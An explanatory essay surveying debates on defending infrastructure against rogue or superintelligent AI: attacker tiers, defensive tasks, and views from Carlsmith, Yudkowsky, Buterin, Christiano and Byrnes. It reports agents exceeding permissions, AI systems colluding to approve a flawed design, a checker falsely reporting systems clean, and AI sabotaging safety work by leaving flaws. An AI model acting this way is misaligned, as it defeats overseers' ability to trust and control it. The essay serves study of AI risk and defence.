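# How capable a tool must be to defend infrastructure against a hostile AI system

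## What has to be defended, and what "capable" means

In computer security, infrastructure means the computers, networks, data centres and control systems on which other services run. Hospitals rely on it to look up patient records, power companies to match supply to demand, and banks to settle payments. Attackers get in through vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make a system do what its owner forbids. Until recently, the attacker was always a person, or a program that a person had written to follow fixed steps. AI systems that can plan and carry out a break-in by themselves could attack without a human ordering it.

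A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) defines a rogue AI as one that operates in ways its developers or users did not intend and outside human control. A misaligned model that its developer can still switch off is therefore not yet rogue. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists behaviour that would count as rogue, such as ignoring instructions, resisting correction or shutdown, trying to escape from the operating environment and seeking unauthorised resources.

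The AI systems that worry these writers are agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines agency as acting autonomously, developing and executing plans, using tools and pursuing goals. Tool AI is a narrow model whose makers have removed or restricted its ability to act on its own. For example, a program that only marks suspicious entries in a server's log is tool AI. It would be an agent if it also decided that someone had broken in and started disconnecting machines.

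Researchers use "loss of control" in a weak and a strong sense. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses the weak sense, in which an agent oversteps its authorisation. The researchers gave five models legitimate, solvable tasks in ten work settings, with no malicious user or instruction, and ran each combination five times. The agent went beyond its permissions in 62 per cent of the 250 runs. The researchers had chosen risky conditions for these runs: strong pressure to reach the goal, weakened constraints, and an unsafe action within the agent's reach. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the rate was 55 per cent when the last two conditions were both present and 0 per cent when they were not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the strong sense, reserving the term for AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control",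 and judges current capabilities still insufficient for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separates active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines the controls, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. Infrastructure has to be defended only against the active kind.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes containing an AI system inside its developer's facilities from stopping it when it tries to do harm. The second approach, protecting the targets, has a large advantage because it works no matter who built the attacker or whether that developer took any care. It also has to cover far more ground. The commentary's list includes food and water supplies, nuclear power plants, self-driving cars and weapons, and an attacker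 could turn much of this equipment against people as well as disable it.

### Three levels of attacker

The agents of 2026 are the weakest attackers considered here. That February, the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report found that AI could help at many steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long sequence of steps alone, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. This finding came before the summer of 2026, when agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators now need tests with live human defenders because the agents have become too capable for simpler tests.

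The next level up is AI that matches the best human hacking teams and runs in many copies, or team-level AI for short. Nobody has reported a system that fully meets this description. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes what one would look like. Such agents could run a whole campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months without human supervision. The paper sets the threshold using a five-grade scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The lowest grade is an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, and the highest is a leading state that can put 1,000 people and $1 billion into a single operation. An agent qualifies at the middle grade, which corresponds to ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. Criminal syndicates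 operate at this grade, and a group of that calibre attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021. The best human teams are in the higher grades, so team-level AI covers a wide range of ability.

The ability to copy an AI agent matters as much as the agent's skill. A criminal group has to recruit people to form a second team, while an agent's operator needs only more computers. The copies can work without rest, each on its own target, and share what they learn. Ee and colleagues see an early sign of this in an espionage campaign that the AI developer Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group probably ran the campaign, in which AI agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations.

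An agent without an operator would have to do more than break in. Ee and colleagues name five jobs: setting up machines to run on, coordinating its copies, obtaining computing power and money, avoiding detection and shutdown, and adapting as defences change. Each gives defenders something to detect or block. A large AI model's files take up hundreds of gigabytes, roughly a hundred thousand times the size of the self-spreading ransomware WannaCry, and running the model keeps specialised processors visibly busy. The agent would therefore find it much harder to hide itself on an office network than to hide a small program there.

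Ee and colleagues offer what they call a suggestive sketch of when AI could carry out a full campaign. It uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the figure was 6 hours 34 minutes. If a full campaign needs a month of work, about 192 hours, the figure must grow 29-fold, or double 4.9 times, which would take until late 2028 at seven months per doubling. The UK AI Security Institute's measurements on hacking tasks start from 1 hour 20 minutes and double every eight months, so the same calculation gives the second quarter of 2030. The true date could be later, because GPT-5.2 managed only 55 minutes at 80 per cent reliability and some steps in a real attack allow one attempt. It could also be earlier. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber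 capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent figure at 4.2 months, and that pace would move the late 2028 date into 2027.

Ee and colleagues treat losing control of such agents as a separate danger from misuse. A government that sends out an agent fears retaliation, has assets that collateral damage might hit, and rarely wants to do all the harm it could. A rogue agent may have none of these restraints, and its victims have no operator to arrest, threaten or bargain with. Control could fail because the agent is misaligned, because an adversary hijacks it, or because many agents interact in ways that none of their operators foresaw. In one of the report's examples, an agent built to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.

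Ee and colleagues consider this unlikely with early systems, which would probably run out of money and computing power. To stay rogue, an agent would also have to keep its goals from drifting and defeat its developer's attempts to regain control of it. Even then, police and network operators might keep the number of rogue agents down, as they do with cybercriminals, leaving what they call the "roaches of the internet". That could change if agents learned to improve themselves cheaply, or if a weak or hostile state sheltered the machines they ran on.

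Superintelligence, the strongest attacker, means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Carlsmith compares people facing it to children facing adults, "except much more so". A superintelligence might find attacks that no human has thought of and deceive both a system and the people who guard it. No one has built one, so every claim about what would stop it rests on argument.

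### Six defensive tasks

Defending infrastructure involves several jobs, and a defender may be good at some and useless at others. The first job is finding and fixing flaws. If a hospital's remote-login program contains an error that lets strangers in, somebody has to discover it before an attacker does, write a correction and install it on every machine. Installation is often the slow part. Ee and colleagues point to regional utilities, healthcare providers and the maintainers of open-source software, who are poorly equipped to adopt even existing security practices.

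Building systems without flaws avoids that race. A bank that commissions a new payments program can require its engineers to write the core so that no input triggers an unauthorised transfer, and to show this by formal verification. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets a written specification.

Some attackers will get in anyway, and defenders must then detect them. A data centre's staff might notice processors working at full load at night for a customer with no job scheduled. Containing the intruder means stopping its spread, for instance by cutting the link between a power company's office network and its control room. Removing it means wiping every machine it has reached and reinstalling clean software. An intruder can be contained without being removed. Vermeer examined whether the United States could stop a globally distributed rogue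 AI by disabling the internet's address system, and concluded that even a successful shutdown would only hinder or contain the AI. Its copies would keep running, and people would have to remove them by other means.

The last task is recovery, in which the power company restores its control software from an offline copy and gets the power back on. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that the US government make critical infrastructure more resilient, among other measures. A defence that succeeds at removal can still fail at recovery. Vermeer also considered detonating nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck the electronics a rogue AI depends on. He estimated that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and warned that an AI system with shielded or backed-up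 equipment might be less damaged than the people who needed the same infrastructure to fight it.

### Five meanings of "capable"

The claim that a defender must be as capable as its attacker can mean five different things. The first is about skill at the task. A program that finds flaws in code better than any person is superhuman AI in the sense that matters here, even if it can do nothing else. The second is about breadth, the range of tasks a system does well. A superintelligence has both skill and breadth, but checking a proof or scanning a log doesn't obviously require breadth.

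A third meaning of "capable" is free to act alone, which a defender sometimes has to be. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), by the chair of a NATO research group, describes military vehicles whose radio links often fail. Analysts at a distant base cannot respond in time, and the soldiers on the spot have neither the skill nor the time to fight off malicious software. The defending agent therefore has to find and destroy it alone, and the author accepts that human control "will often be impossible". A data centre with engineers on duty all night needs such an agent less.

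Computing power determines how many copies of a defender can run and how long each can work on a problem. The defender may start with more of it. Vermeer points out that a rogue AI would probably have to search for machines and get past their owners' defences on each one, while its pursuers could use whole data centres. He hopes this advantage might make up for the limits people would put on a defending AI to keep control of it.

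Authority is the right and the practical means to change the systems under protection. Without it, even a brilliant defender can only give advice. The address system in Vermeer's study depends on 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Intelligence alone does not give a defender permission to switch off all those servers. Decisions on that scale belong to governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants played the senior committee that advises the American president. Authority also brings risk. Ee and colleagues warn that the privileges that make a defending agent effective, together with its knowledge of the network, make it exceptionally dangerous if an attacker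 takes it over.

How capable a tool must be may therefore depend on the task and the attacker. The table gives one plausible answer for each combination. The entries for team-level AI and superintelligence are conjectures, since no such attacker exists to test them against.

| Task | Agents of 2026 | Team-level AI in many copies | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws | Human experts with current AI tools | AI as skilled as the attacker at this one task, and authority to install fixes fast | Possibly AI of equal skill, since people may not recognise the flaws |
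| Building without flaws | Good engineering practice | Machine-checked proofs for the most important programs | The same proofs, if the specification covers every route of attack |
| Detecting | Monitoring software and human analysts | Narrow AI that watches for large files and busy processors | In dispute: the intruder may do nothing a person would find odd |
| Containing | Staff who can disconnect a machine | Automatic disconnection, with permission in advance | Physical separation, if the people who guard it hold firm |
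| Removing | Wiping the affected machines | Joint action by many operators and countries | Possibly AI with comparable freedom to act |
| Recovering | Ordinary backups | Offline backups and spare equipment | The same, but only after containment or removal |

There are four competing views on how to fill in such a table. The first is that only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence. In *Option control*, Carlsmith finds this hypothesis "worryingly plausible" though not fully obvious. The second is that the work should go to superhuman AI that people have good reason to trust. The third is that human experts working with AI are enough. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a case for equipping them. The fourth relies on mathematics and physics. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards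 That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence must operate within the limits of computation, information theory and the physical world, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits. People who hold these views often have different attackers in mind. CSIS is writing about existing models and Carlsmith about superintelligence, so both could be right.

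## The view that only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence

Carlsmith's hypothesis applies to the strongest attacker, a superintelligence that plans and acts by itself. According to the hypothesis, only another superintelligent agent can keep such an attacker from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could take control whatever others do. If the hypothesis is right, human experts, proof checkers and narrow AI would all fall short, however many there were and however long they had prepared.

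In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith's definition of superintelligence excludes tasks at which nothing could be far better than a human expert. Noughts and crosses is one example, because a careful adult never loses. Even a superintelligent attacker would therefore gain nothing from its intelligence at some tasks. Much of the disagreement is about whether defending a computer network is like noughts and crosses or like a contest in which the cleverer side can always find a new tactic.

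### The three premises

The argument for the hypothesis runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence can find plans for taking power that humans could not have thought of.
2. It can carry out plans that humans do not recognise as harmful until it is too late.
3. Defenders weaker than the attacker therefore cannot block every path to power.

A defence fails if it leaves the attacker even one open path. A power company prepares by imagining attacks and closing off each one, but its list will be incomplete if, as the first premise holds, some attacks are beyond human imagination. The company can also watch its network and step in when something looks wrong, but under the second premise every step of the attack might look like routine maintenance.

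Reading the attacker's plan in advance might not help either. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physics they do not know. He thinks human minds are as poorly understood today as that physics was then, and would be as easy to exploit. He accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at a game as simple as noughts and crosses. Some parts of a guarded network are also simple enough to check completely, but on his view an attacker could still exploit the people guarding it.

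Carlsmith describes two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting that the other wants to steal. The guard may see so many ways to take it, most of them innocent-looking, that he cannot block them all. This supports the third premise, because the guard fails despite being as intelligent as the thief. It also weakens the hypothesis as a guide to defence. A superintelligence guarding a badly built network might fail for the same reason, so a defender of equal intelligence could be necessary but not sufficient.

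Less capable defenders may not be able to stop a superintelligence by outnumbering it. In a discussion under Carlsmith's introduction to his series, one commenter argues that a team of four-year-olds can always beat a single five-year-old, but that some number of five-year-olds could beat any number of four-year-olds. This intuition about children proves little about AI. Still, an AI attacker can copy itself, so the defenders cannot assume that they will outnumber it.

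### Why the defence could recreate the danger

If people accept the hypothesis and build several superintelligent agents to keep one another in check, Carlsmith points out that these agents could take over if they all worked together. People would then have to stop them from cooperating, which he expects to be difficult but does not rule out. For example, the agents might need private channels to coordinate, and their operators might be able to block these. He also suggests that direct collusion may be unrealistic between, say, an AI that patches software at a laboratory in Indonesia and a superintelligence in an American company's data centre.

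Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He argues that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they could reason reliably about one another's code and people could not. In his example, one AI designs a machine and a second AI checks the design on behalf of humans, but the two AIs have different goals and neither shares those of humans. The designer commits to sharing half its gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment by examining the designer's code, it has a reason to approve, and the people in charge see only an approved design. In network defence, the equivalent would be a guard that reports a compromised system as clean.

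Yudkowsky describes existing models as giant matrices of numbers that nobody understands, so his example requires a superintelligence that can understand one. For readers who doubt this is possible, he offers a simpler version in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in the machine's plans. The designer writes the code so that a superhuman checker can see that the new superintelligence will divide the gains between the designer and the checker. Both versions assume that none of the AI systems is loyal to people. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that even a loyal AI would be an adequate defender.

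### How firmly Carlsmith holds the hypothesis

Carlsmith finds the hypothesis plausible but not obvious, and lists several ways it could be false. Agents somewhat less intelligent than the attacker might help a great deal, as might agents that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Protection might come from AI that is superintelligent at security but isn't an agent. People might use tools that contain no AI and whose behaviour they can verify. Some kinds of defence might be so much easier than attack that a weaker defender could win. People could also do part of the work themselves.

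These possibilities depend on a gap in the argument. The first two premises are about what humans cannot foresee or detect, but the third is about every defender weaker than the attacker. An AI system could be far better than people at recognising attacks and still be much less capable than a superintelligence.

Carlsmith's later series builds on this gap. His September 2025 essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* still treats plans that humans could not produce or detect as the core challenge. He expects that stopping them will take superhuman cognitive work, both to recognise a plan in progress and to close off routes beforehand. But weaker, narrower or less independent AI systems might do this work together, with some help from people, so it does not have to come from the same sort of superintelligent agent. This point, which was in a footnote in the earlier essay, is now part of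 the main argument.

Carlsmith's hope rests on what he admits is an intuition that a large amount of nearly superintelligent work could replace a smaller amount of fully superintelligent work, partly because judging a plan can be easier than inventing one. He concedes that the attacker might still have the advantage. He is much less hopeful about using AI systems that may themselves be scheming, which he calls "extremely dicey". He thinks that restricting what AI systems can do works best before superintelligence, and that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, developers will probably also need a mature science of controlling AI systems' motivations.

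The argument's second premise may fail for weaker attackers. If people can detect every strategy an AI system can devise, they don't need a superhuman defender to spot its attacks, though they still have to look at enough of its actions and respond in time. Carlsmith warns that AI abilities are likely to be lopsided, so a system that is ordinary in most respects might still devise attacks that people miss.

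### Yudkowsky's argument about weak systems

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, that any AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to prevent the danger. He expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AI system capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do so too. He argues that building something weak and harmless would not stop them, just as building a sponge, which is also harmless, would not prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later.

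Somebody therefore has to use AI to do something large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train and run AI models. He says he does not advocate this, and that the example mildly overstates the power a pivotal act requires.

An AI system that could perform such an act would have to work out things that people cannot, so it would not be weak enough to be safe. Yudkowsky concludes that no "pivotal weak act" exists. He argues that having people check the plan first would not solve the problem either, because if they can foresee all its effects, the AI is much weaker than humans in that field and they could not have needed it.

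Carlsmith thinks there is a middle ground, a "sweet spot" of AI systems that can greatly improve humanity's ability to cope but cannot overpower it, given the precautions people take. He includes systems that are safe because people restrict them, not just the kind Yudkowsky is looking for, which are safe because they are weak. Yudkowsky replies that confinement works only on relatively weak AI, since the human operators are not secure. They therefore differ over whether AI becomes useful enough to change the situation before it becomes too capable to confine.

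The claim that no weak act exists rests partly on nobody having named one, which is limited evidence. Yudkowsky also requires a single act that stops every other developer. Making millions of computers harder to break into would not meet that standard, although it could decide whether a particular attack succeeds. He would reply that secure computers are not enough, because in *AGI Ruin* a sufficiently capable AI develops its own technology and stops depending on human infrastructure. Well-protected hospitals and power stations would not stop it from winning after that point, though they might make its first steps harder.

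Yudkowsky's argument depends on researchers having much less than a hundred years to make AI safe and on the first serious failure being fatal. He does not claim that safety would be impossible if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

### The case for not building it

If nothing weaker can stop a superintelligence, and a group of superintelligences might side against people, the obvious precaution is not to build one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, draw this conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* describes human extinction as the most likely result of rushing into smarter-than-human AI, but explains that the book's title does not express complete certainty.

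Prevention would need wide agreement. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the most powerful developers would only buy time unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Another page on the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, reports that some officials in Washington share the authors' concerns but cannot solve the problem unless far more officials in the United States and abroad join them.

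A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer considers three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, which the three premises are meant to settle.

Carlsmith draws a less definite conclusion. He thinks that giving up or delaying some of the benefits of superintelligence should be an option, but he concentrates on how to build it safely because somebody may well build it soon. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for Anthropic, according to the episode list of *Joe Carlsmith Audio*. Someone can therefore take the hypothesis seriously and still work for a company that builds advanced AI.

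### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, misaligned AI systems gain the trust of companies and governments, combine into one called Consensus-1, and kill everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. He finds this inconsistent with the scenario's own forecast that medicine will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit people's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

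His biological example shows how a defence can work without foreseeing the attack. He roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he considers enough to stop even measles. An air filter can work without anyone knowing which germ is coming. People may therefore be able to block plans they didn't anticipate, which weakens the step from the first premise to the third. Devices that detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment would challenge the second premise, because they could reveal a disease designed to spread unnoticed.

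Buterin applies similar reasoning to computers. An attacker will find many flaws if it alone has a superintelligent tool for finding them, but if software developers have such tools too, they can remove the flaws before releasing their programs. This reply challenges the third premise, since the attacker would have fewer paths to try. People who look to mathematical and physical limits for protection make the same point more generally.

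There is little evidence for this optimism. Buterin extrapolates from a chart, obtained from an AI research tool, that shows error rates in code falling, and he acknowledges that leading security experts are mostly less hopeful. He expects some flaws to remain where people struggle to define what a program should do, but not where the requirement is as clear as preventing an outsider from taking over a system that keeps people alive. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times faster than humans could not produce code without such flaws, superintelligence would be far weaker than the scenario assumes.

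Collective defence also depends on three conditions that Buterin sets out. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. It must be unable to break into everyone's defences at once. It must also not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. For the last condition, he accepts that the defender must come close to the attacker's ability, and he wants people to have an AI on their side that is only "slightly less" superintelligent than the one trying to persuade them.

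Buterin also requires less of a defence than the third premise does. An AI system that already holds a powerful position has something to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. A defence could then succeed while leaving some paths open. Carlsmith likewise thinks obstacles can affect a superintelligence's incentives even when they do not close every path.

### How large the attacker's lead would be

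All this assumes that the defenders' AI is not far behind the attacker's. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that a small lead becomes a large one if growth speeds up as systems improve. If all systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. But suppose one system starts 10 per cent ahead, and each system's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its capability. When the weaker system has doubled in capability, the leader is 22 per cent ahead, and when the weaker has grown tenfold, the leader is 11 times as capable. A breakthrough could have the same effect without warning.

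In the discussion thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) answers that a six-month lead would probably be too large for the defenders. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the work of making an AI system safe to delay a careful company by more than that. Tom Davidson replies in the same thread that a six-month delay seems tolerable, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. Neither supports his figure with measurements.

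Kokotajlo's more serious objection is that the scenario contains no loyal AI to defend against the hostile one. The developers in the scenario wrongly believe they have solved the problem of making AI trustworthy. Another participant, writing as abramdemski, adds that defensive technology would come from AI systems that had already formed a coalition and could build it badly or not at all. This also counters Buterin's point about the 100 million copies, because they might be able to write flawless code but unwilling to do so.

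Davidson thinks people might catch such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the AI had missed a good idea, the company could investigate. Kokotajlo doubts that the staff would agree on what an omission meant, though he accepts that the situation would be different if the entire company distrusted its AI.

Having several competing AI systems helps only if at least one of them sides with people. A participant, GideonF, suggests that a misaligned AI might help humanity defeat two others in return for 80 per cent of all future resources, because an alliance of the three AIs would give it only a third. Thane Ruthenis responds that people could not enforce this deal or trust any tool the AI gave them to check it. Lukas Finnveden thinks the AI systems are likely, but not certain, to cooperate with each other,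 and doubts that humanity would credibly offer so much.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, questions whether protective AI arrives in time even when somebody could build it. He asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. This single example concerns what developers choose to build more than what they can build, but it counts against assuming that defences will improve automatically as attackers do.

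These objections do not refute the premise that people cannot foresee all of a superintelligence's plans, and Buterin's sensors only partly answer the worry about detecting those plans. The conclusion that the defender must be another superintelligent agent is much weaker, because general protections can block unforeseen attacks and AI below superintelligence can notice things that people miss. The pessimistic case is strongest where one developer's misaligned AI is far ahead and nobody has a loyal AI close behind it. Buterin calls defence unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, and Kokotajlo agrees that slower development would leave more room for defence.

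## The view that trusted superhuman AI should do the defending

An aligned AI pursues the goals its developers and users intend. If developers could build one that was better than any person at computer security, a bank could have it attack the bank's own payments system. The AI would look for flaws and write fixes, and the bank would install them. A hostile AI that arrived a year later might be just as skilled, but it would find most of the flaws gone. Hospitals and power companies could run copies of the same defender. On this view, the defender must arrive earlier than the attacker or in greater numbers, and people need good reason to trust it, but it does not have to be cleverer.

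In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, describes how this might happen. He thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that AI of roughly human ability will be easy to align. Aligned copies would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones. If they became good enough at finding and patching security holes, defence could become easier than attack, and people might contain even extremely capable AI. The aligned majority could also use its numbers to set up standards and monitoring that keep misaligned systems rare.

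Karnofsky says this story needs luck. He claims only that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is more than 10 per cent even if the field of AI safety barely grows. He was optimistic partly because developers at the time trained models mostly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. He guessed that training would become riskier.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued more bluntly in a public debate that good people will use their powerful good AI to stop bad people's powerful bad AI. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes replies that this fails if nobody knows how to make a powerful good AI. Byrnes expects LeCun's proposed design to produce systems that pursue their own interests with no regard for people.

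### AI for AI safety

Next year's attacker may outclass a defender that is superhuman this year. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith therefore treats defence as something people must renew with each generation of AI. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already work with safely to improve their safety methods, their estimates of risk and their ability to slow development. Those improvements let them work safely with the next generation. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

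A developer could use a model that is very good at finding flaws, but has no realistic way of taking power, to repair the software that will confine the next model. The next model, working inside that stronger confinement, could then rewrite more of the software and help watch for intruders. Carlsmith suggests that if AI can formally verify enough code, it could radically change the basic level of security across the world. He also suggests using AI to monitor for rogue activity and detect attempts to manipulate people. Even ordinary commercial AI might help by competing for money that a rogue agent would otherwise earn easily, though he doubts that safety work should concentrate on this.

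The process works best while AI is still in the sweet spot, too weak to overpower humanity. Different tasks may have different sweet spots, and better defences widen all of them, because a model that could have escaped from a badly secured data centre may be unable to escape from a well-secured one. Hardening infrastructure therefore gives people more time to harden it further. Carlsmith sees a case for saving any slowdown in AI development for the sweet spot, when each extra month yields the most AI work on safety, but he does not think the case is conclusive. Earlier restraint might make later restraint easier, and people have reason to doubt a developer who moves as fast as possible while promising to slow down at the last moment.

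Carlsmith calls the capability range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people depend on it choosing not to. A defender this capable has to be aligned, because confinement no longer makes it safe.

Carlsmith argues that this approach does not need the single decisive act that Yudkowsky demands, because many people and AI systems could each make a small improvement that together amount to a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Patching a hospital's login program would be one such improvement. Whether enough of them would be made in time is a separate question.

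Carlsmith names three basic objections to his own proposal. People may be unable to tell whether the AI's work is good. A misaligned AI may deliberately do worse work on safety than on other projects. And the sweet spot may not exist, as Yudkowsky believes.

People can judge some of an AI's computer security work by testing it. If an AI reports a flaw in a bank's software, engineers can ask it to demonstrate the break-in on a test copy and then check that the fix stops it. A report that no flaws remain is much harder to check, so a saboteur could fix 99 flaws and leave one to use later. Carlsmith also worries about more ordinary failures, such as AI learning to improve AI long before it learns to do safety work, or companies putting too little computing power into defence.

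Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, object that people must align AI before they can safely use it, and that the plan lacks an explanation of how they will do this. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders believed in early 2024 that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. Carlsmith accepts that using AI for safety may fail, but thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on the most powerful available tool without seriously trying it.

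A commenter on the essay also points out that Carlsmith's simple model follows one developer, which must keep its AI within the range it can handle safely, while humanity's survival depends on every developer doing the same. Carlsmith replies that he chose this simplification knowingly. The omission matters a great deal for infrastructure, because a power company may face an AI that escaped from a developer the company has never heard of.

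### The strategy-stealing assumption

Suppose a developer lets a hostile AI loose, but people with aligned AI still hold most of the world's computers and money. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has analysed this contest using what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use. The term comes from game theory, where the first player in certain games can adopt any winning strategy the second player might have.

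Suppose a misaligned AI controls one of 100 equal data centres, and people with equally capable aligned AI control the other 99. The misaligned AI doubles its holdings by selling services and buying equipment. If the other operators do the same, there will be 200 data centres, and the misaligned AI will control two of them, which is still 1 per cent. But the misaligned AI cannot copy a plan that needs 99 data centres when it has only one.

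This calculation is about shares of influence, and it is less reassuring for someone who runs a power grid. If the misaligned AI blacks out a city, the residents aren't helped by having an AI that could black out another one. Christiano recognises that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying it. Defending infrastructure depends mostly on being able to stop attacks, which copying does not provide.

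Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and regards a failure to solve alignment as the most important. If every very capable AI turns out to be misaligned, "build a very capable AI" is a strategy that helps the AI and that people cannot copy. Several other failures come from the fact that the majority consists of human beings:

- An AI that does not need living people can threaten to release a plague, and people have no equivalent threat. This may be partly offset by the AI's own dependence on complicated machinery.
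- An aligned AI takes its goals from people, so an attacker can change what it does by persuading them, without touching its software.
- An AI that doesn't mind destroying everything can demand half the world's resources in return for holding back, even if it started with 1 per cent.
- AI systems whose goals are easy to write down may combine more efficiently than people, who have to negotiate.

People also spend resources on things other than the contest. If the misaligned AI invests everything it has and people invest only a tenth of what they have, its one data centre competes against the equivalent of 9.9. It could then end up with about 9 per cent of the influence, up from 1 per cent.

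Wei Dai, a critic of the assumption, sees a tension between obedience and competitiveness. An AI that defers to its users will repeat their mistakes, and people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answers that an aligned AI should act on what its users would want on reflection, including their wish to stay in control, and that it could draw on the judgement of systems smarter than those users. This is a demanding standard for alignment, since the AI must correctly work out preferences that its users have not yet formed. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is really true, but he treats it as a good enough approximation to start from, and then looks at what would make it fail.

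### Byrnes's argument that good AI would often fail

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful good AI would fail to stop powerful bad AI in many scenarios. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. Byrnes does not expect better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society to solve the problem.

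In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he assumes for the sake of argument that alignment has an easy technical solution. He still expects somebody to build an AI that escapes control, so defenders must still expect a hostile AI. He thinks some people will want an AI that is determined to make them rich or win a war, while others will think it unethical to build only obedient AI, or will want to see what happens.

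One of Byrnes's reasons is that attacking may be easier than defending, since an attacker needs only one open path. According to Seth Herd in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Byrnes focuses on ruthless attacks soon after a misaligned AI appears, before anyone has fully hardened society and its networks. Herd says Byrnes focuses above all on attempts to start a nuclear war, which patching a bank's software would not prevent.

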